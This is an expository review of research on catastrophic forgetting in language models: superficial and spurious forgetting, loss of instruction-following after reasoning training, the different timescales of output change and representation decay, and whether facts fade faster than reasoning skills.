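A format change can look like lost knowledge, as it did in the models that answered questions with code. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) calls one version of this "superficial forgetting". After training that taught a model school mathematics but worsened its performance on other tasks, the model often reasoned coherently about a multiple-choice question without picking an option. The scoring software marked any reply without the phrase "The answer is" as wrong.

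*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* lets us estimate how much of a loss in score comes from a change in output format. The prompts specified a final line for each answer, and a Qwen model fine-tuned to reason in Greek left it out of 24% of its answers. The table compares this model's scores with those of the original model, first on all answers and then only on those with the requested line.

| Subject | All answers: original | All answers: fine-tuned | With the line: original | With the line: fine-tuned |
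|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Commonsense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

The gap almost disappears in mathematics, but more than half of it remains in the other two subjects. Leaving out the incomplete answers may make the fine-tuned model look better than it is, since a model may be more likely to omit the line on questions it has trouble answering. The rate of format failures also varied widely with the random seed. Three otherwise identical runs of an earlier recipe left out the line in 3%, 10% and 41% of answers. RL with a reward for checkable answers later cut the 24% failure rate to 2.5%, and a control run with random rewards brought no such improvement.

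Tang and colleagues report that eight models fine-tuned on English mathematical reasoning solved 56.0% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard competition, compared with 11.3% for the original models. But their scores on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages, fell from 90.6% to 50.2% on a measure that extracts the answer after a set prefix. This drop probably has a similar cause, because models that improved so much at competition mathematics are unlikely to have forgotten school arithmetic.

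### Following instructions after reasoning training

Training on long worked solutions often makes models worse at following instructions about the form of an answer, such as writing only in lowercase. IFEval tests whether models follow such instructions on general requests, and MathIF adds them to mathematics problems. Tang and colleagues measured the change in the eight mathematics models and in eight other models fine-tuned on programming.

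| Models | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Following instructions (IFEval) | 71.3% | 52.7% |
| Mathematics | Following all instructions on a problem (MathIF) | 50.1% | 21.3% |
| Mathematics | Correct answers on the same problems | 40.6% | 65.0% |
| Programming | Following instructions (IFEval) | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| Programming | Solving programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 20.1% | 55.5% |

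In one case, a model had to answer entirely in lowercase. It solved the problem but used a capital R in its solution.

These are released models with varied training, so they don't show which method makes models worse at following instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MathIF, compares several ways of training a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 base model. Before this training, the model followed every instruction on 16.0% of the 420 problems. SFT on 18,000 worked solutions lowered this to 7.9%, and RL that rewarded correct answers lowered it to 10.5%. RL that also gave a small reward for using the markers around the reasoning lowered it to 14.5%. All three versions became better at mathematics. The advantage of RL over SFT is less clear in the other three models that Fu and colleagues trained, where no method lowered the score by much more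 than 2 points.

Forgetting may not be the whole explanation, because reasoning before an answer can itself make a model neglect instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked existing models to reason step by step, without further training, and Llama 3 8B's score on IFEval fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. That drop is nearly as large as the one in the mathematics models, although the two studies scored IFEval differently. The models often concentrated on the content and overlooked a simple rule, or added a helpful remark that broke one. Reasoning helped with some formats, including valid JSON.

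Fu and colleagues found further signs that part of the problem arises while the model is answering. When they repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed every instruction on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The reminder would not have helped if the model had lost the ability to follow these instructions.

Learning to reason does not always make a model much worse at following instructions. Li and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its reasoning mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, scored 83.3%, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. Their developers may have included instruction-following in the later training, in which case the models would have practiced other formats besides worked solutions.

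## Is forgotten content erased or only suppressed?

A model that has stopped producing some content usually still stores it, at least at first. The stored content can decay too, but in the experiments that tracked both storage and output, it decayed much more slowly than the output changed. The measured rate of forgetting for a fact or rule can therefore depend on whether researchers test what the model writes or what its weights still store.

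### Answers that come back

Some of the earlier evidence that forgotten content is only suppressed comes from changing the prompt. If a few extra words can restore an ability, the weights must still hold it. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that fine-tuning biases a model's inference about which task it faces, so it performs the new task when the user wants the old one. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) summarizes evidence that the old behavior returned when prompts looked less like the fine-tuning data. It also cites later work in which part of a worked explanation, or even a meaningless suffix, brought lost behavior back.

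Retraining gives stronger evidence. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them, such as where someone was born. Next they trained it on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps and later recovered only to about 20%.

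Zheng and colleagues tested whether the facts were still in the model by taking copies of it from different points in training. They retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data didn't contain the tested answers, so a model that had lost them should have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of training scored 96%.

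Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. They conclude that the model had lost its "task alignment", its ability to apply what it knew to the task, and they report a similar recovery for refusals. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the original question-answering training had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that training. Freezing the model's lowest layers raised its final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and mixing in a fifth of the old data raised it to 77%.

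But the term "task alignment" mostly names the effect without explaining it. The old and new questions had the same format, so format specialization can't explain why the model answered one set and failed the other.

### An artificial language with deleted rules

Luo and colleagues measured both rates of forgetting in an artificial language, where they knew exactly what the model had learned and what the later training left out.

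Each sequence in the language starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces this symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and four rounds produce 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six alternative pairs, which are interchangeable, much as "begin" and "start" are in English. No two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work backward from a sequence to its starting symbol. The rules allow about 11 trillion sequences.

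Luo and colleagues trained a transformer, the standard type of language model, with 12.6 million weights on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of each symbol's six pairs and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. This training never directly penalized the deleted pairs.

Luo and colleagues tested the model's output by having it write thousands of sequences and counting how often it used a deleted pair. To test what the model still represented, they replaced one pair in a sequence with a deleted alternative for the same symbol and compared the model's internal states with and without the replacement. Nearly identical states meant that the model still treated the deleted pair as another way to write that symbol. The researchers also checked whether the model could predict the end of a sequence when the earlier part contained deleted pairs.

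Early in fine-tuning, the share of deleted pairs in the model's output fell from one half to nearly zero, but the model could still interpret them. Its internal states still represented deleted and kept pairs as equivalent, and its predictions from deleted pairs remained close to the best possible. The equivalence and the predictions got worse only after orders of magnitude more steps.

### Why the two losses have different speeds

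The output changed after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the representations decayed after a number proportional to 1/η², as the earlier comparison of learning rates suggested. Tripling the learning rate therefore cuts the first number to a third and the second to a ninth.

These proportions follow from how small changes to the weights add up. The training algorithm, Adam, makes each change about as large as η, however strong the signal from the data. If the data keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the weight typically moves only η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is then:

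steady pushes: t = D/η

random pushes: t = (D/η)²

If D/η is 100, steady pushes take 100 steps and random ones about 10,000. Tripling the learning rate reduces these to about 33 and 1,100.

The measured times suggest that a steady push away from the deleted pairs changes the output, while accumulated noise from sampling different data in each batch damages the representations.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Luo and colleagues changed the loss to ignore any token the model already considered very unlikely. The model's use of deleted pairs then leveled off at a small value, but the representations decayed on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. In the second, they pulled the weights gently back toward their original values throughout fine-tuning. The output changed as fast as before, but when the pull was strong enough,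 the representations lasted the whole run.

A lower learning rate delays the decay of stored content more than it delays the change in output, so more of that content should remain when the output changes.

### Some rules disappear from the output sooner

The model stopped using some deleted rules earlier than others. Level-1 rules produce neighboring tokens, while a level-4 rule connects the two halves of the sequence. With k rules kept per symbol, the time until the model stopped using a deleted rule at level ℓ was proportional to:

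k^(ℓ/2)

A level-4 rule lasts about 5.2 times (3^1.5) as long as a level-1 rule when three rules are kept, and about 11 times as long when five are kept.

The proposed reason is that the data gives a weaker signal about higher-level rules. Deleting a level-1 rule greatly changes which token is likely to follow a given neighbor. A level-4 rule affects individual tokens only through about k⁴ combinations of lower rules, and their effects largely average out. The remaining change in probability is proportional to 1/√(k⁴), and a weaker signal takes proportionally longer to change the output.

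This argument strictly applies only to level 1. It treats the model as a simple readout from fixed internal features. Luo and colleagues trained a simplified model of that kind, and it matched the real model at level 1 but was slower at higher levels. They consider it an open question why the formula still fits at those levels.

### Losing French

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with natural language. They trained a model with about 34 million weights on documents that switched randomly between English and French, then continued training on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100. Its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100, when it became worse at distinguishing French sentences from shuffled ones.

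Retraining on bilingual text gave a similar result. A copy from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, but copies from step 1,000 onward took nearly as long to relearn it as a model that had only learned English took to learn it. The pattern was similar when the model lost English instead, and when the second language was Turkish, which has less in common with English.

The delay was much shorter here than in the artificial language. A hundred steps were about 3 million tokens, or a thousandth of the original training. So storage can start to decay early, even if the output changes first.

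The evidence from larger models is weaker. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code rewritten to use only one style of indentation or text formatting. They found a similar delay only "in limited cases".

### Facts that vanish and return

Palit and colleagues saw their pattern of collapse, partial recovery and slow decline in a small transformer that had learned facts about 4,000 invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. The researchers split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, then gave people in group A answers from one half and people in group B answers from the other. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

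Recall of group A's facts fell from nearly 100% to 53% by step 30, then rose to 93%, although none of these facts appeared in the new data. It later fell to 75%. Recall of group B's facts hardly changed during the initial collapse. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

A version of the model without feedforward layers, one of the two main components of a transformer, collapsed further, to 12%. It had mostly stopped giving answers from group A's half, but among the answers in that half, it still ranked the correct one first for 86% of group A's facts.

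Palit and colleagues explain this with a much simpler network called an associative memory. It maps a key, which stands for a question about a person, to a value, which is the answer. Each key consists of a part that all keys share and a part of its own:

key = √α × shared part + √(1 − α) × own part

The shared part represents what the questions have in common, such as their wording, and α sets its size. The network turns the key into an internal state, rescales this state to a fixed length, and reads the answer from it. Transformers also do this rescaling, which is called normalization.

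Training the network on a new fact also moves the internal states of the old facts, because the old and new keys overlap by about α. At first, the network spreads its predictions for the new people across both halves of the answers, but all the correct answers are in group B's half. Every new fact therefore pushes the old states toward that half, which makes group A's answers less likely. The old states shift together and barely move relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes the facts survives.

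The network learns this shared shift much faster than the individual answers. In the simulation, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts. The average error on the new facts affected every state with a weight of 0.5, while the error on one new fact affected its own state with a weight of 1/128, which is 64 times smaller. Models learn a shared format before individual content for a similar reason.

Normalization then reverses the shift. It gives each state a fixed length, so enlarging the shared part shrinks the part that identifies the fact. At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift makes those answers harder to produce, so training reduces it for old and new facts alike. In simulations without normalization, the network never recovered group A's facts.

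The slow erosion comes instead from small pushes that each old fact receives from new facts with similar keys. Nothing reverses these pushes, so they accumulate. When the simulated network got a fact about group A wrong, it gave the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a random new fact.

Palit and colleagues also tested the explanation in the transformers. When they subtracted the shared shift from the output scores of the version with feedforward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%, and only slow erosion remained. In the version without these layers, changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to as late as step 100. But the model always recalled between 36% and 44% of the new facts at that point, so recovery depended more on learning the new facts than on the number of steps.

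### The same collapse in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights that had learned from ordinary text. They tracked 422 real facts, 87% of which the model recalled at the start. In separate runs, they trained it on facts about invented people or on facts about real products and their manufacturers.

At several points, they also took a copy of the model and, for each weight matrix in its layers, removed the strongest single direction of change since fine-tuning began. The shared shift should lie mostly in these directions.

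| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old facts after edit | New facts recalled | New facts after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

The edit restored many of the old facts in both runs, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Without the edit, recall partly recovered in the run with invented people but kept falling in the run with real products, even after the model had learned every new fact. The edit recovered most of the facts lost in this decline, though they might have looked erased from the model's answers alone.

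Palit and colleagues suggest that the products' names explain the difference. A car's name is a clue that its manufacturer is a carmaker, so the shared shift continued to help the model predict the new answers, and training never reversed it. The invented people's names contained no such clues. However, the two sets of facts also differed in other ways, and this comparison used only one pretrained model.

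The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned, so it could have worked just by returning the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the edited model with the unedited one at the point in training when the unedited one knew as many new facts. In the run with real products, both knew 66% of the new facts at that point, but the edited model recalled 79% of the old ones and the unedited model 72%.

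Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise, while Palit and colleagues attribute it to interference from particular new facts. Both processes could occur in the same model. The artificial language contained nothing new to learn after the deletion, so it was a good setting for isolating noise. The invented biographies gave the model new associations that could interfere with the old ones.

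The fast losses also differ in whether they can be reversed. The model never went back to writing the deleted pairs, probably because the new data directly trained it not to. Even when Luo and colleagues gave it the first half of a sequence containing deleted pairs, it almost always continued with kept ones. In contrast, nothing in the new data contradicted group A's facts. They disappeared as a side effect, and training could reverse the loss once the loss no longer helped with the new facts.

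### What relearning can prove

A relearning test needs a comparison with a model that never learned the content, because some content is quick to learn anyway. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights typically needed only about four updates to learn a new invented fact. If a forgotten fact returned after four updates, that alone would not show that it had only been suppressed.

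Zhou's experiment compared how well a model learned the same facts after different earlier training. One version first learned facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium." A second saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" just as often but never together, and a third learned the wrong element for Myrorak. Each version then trained on the same stream of other facts before being trained on the original facts.

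After 100 training steps on the other facts, relearning a fact took about 0.7 fewer updates (roughly 18%) if the model had learned it before. Learning the wrong element first gave no detectable advantage, so practice with the question alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model had only partly forgotten the facts, but the advantage remained when Zhou adjusted for how strongly the model still favored the right answers.

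The relearning advantage also stayed about the same from step 50 to step 250, while the model's visible preference for the learned answers shrank and then partly returned. Apparent forgetting is therefore not a reliable measure of how much remains stored.

Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. In the artificial language, the longer the model had trained without the deleted rules, the longer it took to relearn them, even while its representations were still intact. The model had come to assign these rules lower and lower probability, and retraining had to reverse that first. Relearning level-1 rules always took longer than learning them from scratch. The model relearned higher-level rules much faster than a new model could learn them, but most of this advantage disappeared once the representations had decayed. Luo and colleagues ran this test with a single random seed.

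The result of a relearning test can also depend on the retraining data, so a failed test may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) examined models after unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular content. In the main experiments, retraining on as little as 10% of the removed data restored performance. After one unlearning method, however, retraining on unrelated data did not undo the changes, although the models otherwise still worked fairly well.

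Some studies use more than relearning to look for traces of forgotten content. O'Neill and colleagues taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts in sequence, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled. When they taught each fact by repeating a single statement, the model ended up answering only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. In 54 cases, it failed every question about a fact. In the median case, the sentence stating the fact still had 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned it. The model often answered with the most recent fact instead.

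This is weaker evidence than a recovered answer. It relies on one sentence per fact, and the researchers did not show that the model could answer the questions again.

*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a similar trace in a speech model that had lost German. The model relearned German faster than control models did, and this advantage came mainly from its early layers, which process sounds.

### Different order, different clock

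Content may disappear from a model's output in a different order from the one in which its stored representations decay. In the artificial language, low-level rules disappeared from the output well before high-level ones, but the representations at the three levels Luo and colleagues probed began to decay at about the same time. If facts and skills behaved like this, a test of the model's answers could suggest that one lasts much longer than the other, even if there were almost no difference in how long their stored representations last.

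Facts can disappear from a model's output quickly too, so the speed of loss doesn't distinguish them from formats or refusals. OLMo's recall of real facts fell from 87% to 28% in 80 steps, and most of the lost facts could be recovered by changing the weights. The drop depended heavily on the new data, since recall was still 73% at the same step in the run with real products.

These experiments used models with at most a few billion weights, mostly artificial data and no RL. Luo and colleagues studied only SFT and leave RL to future work. None of the experiments tracked how a refusal or a value is stored over the long run, so their timescales can't yet be applied directly to an assistant's behavior.

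It is also unclear how soon ordinary fine-tuning starts to damage what a model has stored. Representations of French began to decay after about 100 steps, while the model that Zheng and colleagues trained on biographies still had 96% of its old answers after tens of thousands of steps. The learning rate, which was 12 times higher in the French experiment, may explain some of this difference. If decay follows the 1/η² rule, 100 steps at the higher rate would correspond to about 14,400 at the lower one. The comparison is rough because the models, data and tests of storage also differed.

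## Do facts fade faster than reasoning skills?

Facts don't always fade faster than reasoning skills. Models start losing new facts soon after learning them, but they can also lose a newly taught calculation method within twenty training steps. In one experiment, editing a model's weights damaged its recall of facts more than its logical deduction, but damaged its arithmetic even more. A model can also retain facts it already knows well after training on a million new ones, if the new ones don't resemble them.

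### New facts fade quickly at first

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked a model's knowledge of new facts step by step. They used GPT-4 to write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the pretraining data of the open model OLMo. The model saw some passages ten times, 100 steps apart, others in ten different paraphrases, and the rest only once. All other training text was ordinary pretraining data, so the training was benign.

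After each exposure, the probability that the model gave to the right words jumped and then began to fall. Chang and colleagues measured the share of the gain that remained t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (log-probability at t − log-probability before the first exposure) / (log-probability at the peak − log-probability before the first exposure)

R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the model is back where it started. When they plotted R against the logarithm of the number of steps, it fell along a nearly straight line:

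R(t₁) − R(t₂) ≈ a × log(t₂/t₁)

The constant a measures how fast the gain disappears. Chang and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 fits their other figures. If a is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slows down. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula describes a logarithmic decline.

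The table shows results for the 7-billion-weight model after training on 500 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues give the fitted endpoints in tokens, converted here to steps at about 4.2 million tokens per step.

| Test | Same text: a | Same text: steps until the gain is gone | Paraphrases: a | Paraphrases: steps until the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence from the passage | 0.25 | 25,000 | 0.21 | 56,000 |
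| Completing a reworded sentence | 0.25 | 23,000 | 0.23 | 21,000 |
| Combining several sentences | 0.20 | 50,000 | 0.15 | 181,000 |

The endpoints are rough because the model trained for only 1,500 steps after the last exposures, and anything beyond that is extrapolated. The experiment also measured probabilities rather than answers, so it doesn't show when the model would have started getting questions wrong.

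Repeating the same text raised the probabilities more than paraphrasing it did, but the model usually lost this gain faster. By step 2,000, the remaining improvement was about the same for both methods.

The last row of the table is the closest thing to a skill in this experiment, because the model has to combine facts that the passage never states together. That ability faded more slowly than recall of single sentences, but it also grew less, and the straight line fitted it less well. The difference in fading shrank when Chang and colleagues cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. With the smaller batch and repeated text, the constant was 0.26 for combining sentences and 0.31 for completing one.

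The model forgot sooner when trained with smaller batches. With batches a sixteenth the size, the gain on sentences from a repeated passage ran out about 37 times sooner, measured in tokens. Most of this difference comes from taking more steps, because the model takes sixteen times as many to get through the same text. Measured in steps, the gain ran out after about 11,000 instead of about 25,000. The extra steps explain much less of the loss for combining paraphrased sentences, where the gain ran out after about 7,300 steps instead of 181,000.

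Chang and colleagues use these results to explain why models know so little about obscure subjects. If a fact appears in the training data so rarely that the model forgets it between appearances, the gains never add up. A common fact reappears before the model has lost the previous gain, so the fact's probability keeps rising until the model can produce it as an answer.

### The learning rate matters more than the number of steps

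The rate of forgetting also depended on the learning rate. OLMo forgot repeated text more slowly late in pretraining, when the learning rate was lower. When Chang and colleagues trained copies of the model from three stages of pretraining at the same constant learning rate, the latest copy did not forget more slowly than the earlier ones.

*Octen-WebGR* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that stores the locations of 201 million web pages in its weights. Given a search query such as "nyt connections", the model produces a two-token code for the page the user probably wants. Each query-page pair is much like an isolated fact, although the codes for similar pages often share the first token.

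Xu and colleagues added up the learning rate over every step after a pair last appeared. In the first round of training, the right page stayed among the model's top ten results until this sum reached about 0.29. Forgetting was half complete at 0.42 and complete above about 0.56. At a constant learning rate of 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, which they used in smaller experiments, these sums correspond to about 8,300, 12,000 and 16,000 steps. The number of steps alone predicted forgetting poorly. In a later round, the model retained some pairs through 5,900 steps at a low learning rate as well as it retained pairs it had seen more recently.

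The same measure worked for different batch sizes. Xu and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-weight model using half to four times the usual batch size, and a 4-billion-weight model using twice the usual size. They compared how much each pair's gain on the first token shrank as the summed learning rate rose from 0.035 to 0.21. At every batch size, 67–72% of the gain remained in the smaller model and 65–66% in the larger one.

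The forgetting seems to have come from the updates that followed a pair, rather than from a limit on how many pairs the model could hold. Xu and colleagues compared models that had learned 8 million and 32 million pages, using only pairs followed by similar amounts of later training. The models that had learned four times as many pages retained the first token at least as well.

Repeating the same query-page pairs helped the model retain them but didn't help with new queries. The 0.6-billion-weight model ranked the right page first for 20.5% of its training pairs after two exposures to each pair, and for 67.4% after sixteen. As exposures increased, its accuracy on queries it had never seen fell from 17.9% to 14.5%. When Xu and colleagues gave some pages sixteen different queries instead of two queries eight times each, accuracy on new queries was 30.6%, compared with 18.6%.

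Xu and colleagues argue that the summed learning rate also explains the results from OLMo. It fits the slower forgetting at lower learning rates and much of the batch-size effect, but a sum measured on one model doesn't predict when another will forget. At the learning rate OLMo had when the experiment began, its estimated 25,000 steps add up to about 6, roughly ten times the sum at which the retrieval model had lost its pairs. The two experiments also define complete loss differently.

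In Luo and colleagues' artificial language, the summed learning rate predicted changes in output but not the decay of stored rules. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether the retrieval model still stored the pairs it could no longer produce.

### Well-known facts suffer when similar ones arrive

These experiments followed newly learned facts, whereas *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* followed facts that models had already learned well when fine-tuning began. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 facts it had already learned and 8,000 it hadn't. They tested it on other facts of the same kinds that it had already learned well.

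Accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format. It then fell about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy on the other facts ended at 96%. So the damage came from learning new facts, and question-answering practice itself did little harm.

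A second experiment tested why. The researchers invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. After a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by at most 4 points, however many facts the model learned.

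The researchers then replaced one or two tokens in the realistic names with pieces of identifiers. The table shows the results after fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's representations of the new names and of real cities, measured before fine-tuning.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
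| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Realistic, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Realistic, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The differences between the four cases came from how much the new facts resembled the old ones. The amount of training was the same in all four, so neither the number of steps nor the summed learning rate can explain the differences. Limited capacity can't either, because the model had the same number of facts to store in each case.

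The explanation uses an associative memory, as Palit and colleagues did for the collapse and recovery of old facts. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for similar names toward Greece, so the model may start placing Milan there. For a given old fact, the model predicts:

chance of forgetting ≈ g(m / (η × √(S/d)))

Here m is the right answer's lead in score over its closest rival before fine-tuning, η is the learning rate, and d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation. S is the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The function g is decreasing, so a fact with a larger lead is safer. If the model learns a hundred times as many new facts that are equally similar to the old one, √S becomes ten times as large, and the old fact needs ten times the lead to be equally safe. The formula relies on simplifying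 assumptions, and the researchers use it to predict which facts fade more, but not how much more.

The loss is also largely avoidable. When the researchers penalized changes to the model's output probabilities, the model learned the new facts almost as well but lost only about 2 points on the old ones. Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well.

Ordinary instruction data caused less forgetting. After training on 15,000 Alpaca examples, the same model scored 7.4 points below the peak on known facts but only 2.6 points below where it started. A realistic fine-tuning run may therefore make a model forget few well-known facts, especially if the data introduces few new ones.

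### Rare facts are not always the first to go

Chang and colleagues' explanation suggests that rare facts should be the most fragile, because training seldom refreshes them. But a model may answer a question about an obscure subject wrongly even when it has stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that models stored facts from rarely viewed Wikipedia pages nearly as often as facts from popular ones, but had more trouble recalling them. This would make rare facts look weak even before any later training.

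Results from later training are mixed. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) considers only facts that a model got right at the start. Among these, fine-tuning on updated knowledge was more likely to corrupt popular facts, which have more connections to other knowledge. One interpretation in the paper is that models lose rare facts because keeping them contributes little to the training objective, while popular facts change because their connections interfere with the update. The explanation for popular facts fits the experiment with invented places.

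The choice of facts may also explain the result. A model gets most rare facts wrong, and leaving those out makes the test of forgetting fairer, but the few it answers correctly may be unusually well learned.

In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), a model had to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a catalog of gene functions, with their identification numbers. It matched 43 pairs correctly before fine-tuning and got 24 of them wrong at some point during it. How common a term was didn't predict whether the model would forget the pair, though 43 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect. At any given point in training, the model was 90% less likely to forget a pair that was in the training data than one that wasn't.

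### Logic survived an edit that damaged facts and arithmetic

Facts and skills may also depend on different parts of the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted directions in the weights, which are patterns of change across many weights at once, by how strongly the model's loss depends on them. The loss has high curvature in a direction if a small move that way makes predictions much worse, and the direction is flat if the same move makes little difference.

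The measured curvature is an average over many texts, so a mechanism involved in most of them, such as grammar, produces high curvature. A direction that matters for only one memorized passage can look flat because the average includes all the texts it doesn't affect.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature in OLMo 2 7B by running about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W that they edited, they recorded the signals going in and the gradients coming back. They found the main directions vⱼ of the signals, with strengths μⱼ, and the main directions uᵢ of the gradients, with strengths λᵢ. The matrix is then a sum of components, one for each pair of directions:

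W = sum of Cᵢⱼ × uᵢvⱼᵀ

The curvature of each component is approximately λᵢ × μⱼ. In three of the model's 32 layers, the edit kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The edit almost stopped the model from reciting memorized text. In a set of passages from its training data, the share it could complete exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The table shows the effect on some of its other abilities.

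| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Ordering three objects from clues | 56.4% | 60.8% | 108% |
| Trivia, with the relevant article provided | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Facts about people and things (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
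| Counting objects in a list | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The two trivia results are a useful comparison because the questions are of the same kind. The edited model could still find most of the answers when given the article, so the larger loss when it answered from memory probably reflects trouble with recall rather than with understanding questions.

Mathematics, usually considered a reasoning skill, suffered more than fact recall. In one problem about sheep in three cities, the edit damaged the model's arithmetic but not its reasoning. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but it added these up to 220, while the original got 260.

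Merullo and colleagues suggest two explanations for the damage to arithmetic. The model may have memorized many small calculations, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Their experiment can't distinguish the two.

The edit also affected some facts more than others. It barely changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but reduced accuracy on the least common, such as a company's chief executive, by 78% of its original score. The ranking by frequency is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues based it on an earlier model with different training data. Still, the gap between common and rare facts was larger than the gap between facts and mathematics as a whole.

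The results for logic need some caution. The original model scored only 54% on recognizing invalid arguments, where guessing between the two possible answers would score about 50%, so its score had little room to fall. The score on a test of following directions fell from 70.8% to 62.4%. But scores rose on the true-or-false expressions and ordering puzzles, where they had plenty of room to fall.

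Deduction held up about as well as common facts, and arithmetic did worse than many facts, so the claim that skills outlast facts is too broad even for this one model. Studies of later training don't support a fixed order either. Mathematical performance fell in the assistants that Thede and colleagues trained but mostly rose in the released models that Harmon and colleagues compared.

### Does later training damage the same weights?

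Merullo and colleagues edited the model rather than training it further. Their results would predict forgetting only if later training also disturbed the flat directions most, a hypothesis they did not test.

There is a reasonable argument that facts fade faster than reasoning skills. New training text usually depends on the same grammar and general mechanisms as old text, so if an update damages one of these, the loss on the new text rises and later updates repair the damage. Nothing similar protects a direction that matters only for recalling the name of an obscure company's chief executive. Random changes of the kind that Luo and colleagues studied could build up there without affecting the loss on the new data.

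The main argument against it is that flat directions are, on average, the safest ones to move in. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes how much a model forgets after a small change to its weights with an approximation:

forgetting ∝ (distance moved)² × curvature in that direction

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses the same reasoning and warns that movement in high-curvature directions can sharply damage existing abilities. Under this approximation, moving one unit in a direction with curvature 100 does as much harm as moving ten units in a direction with curvature 1. Later training could therefore damage general abilities more than rare facts, even if it moved the weights much further in the flat directions.

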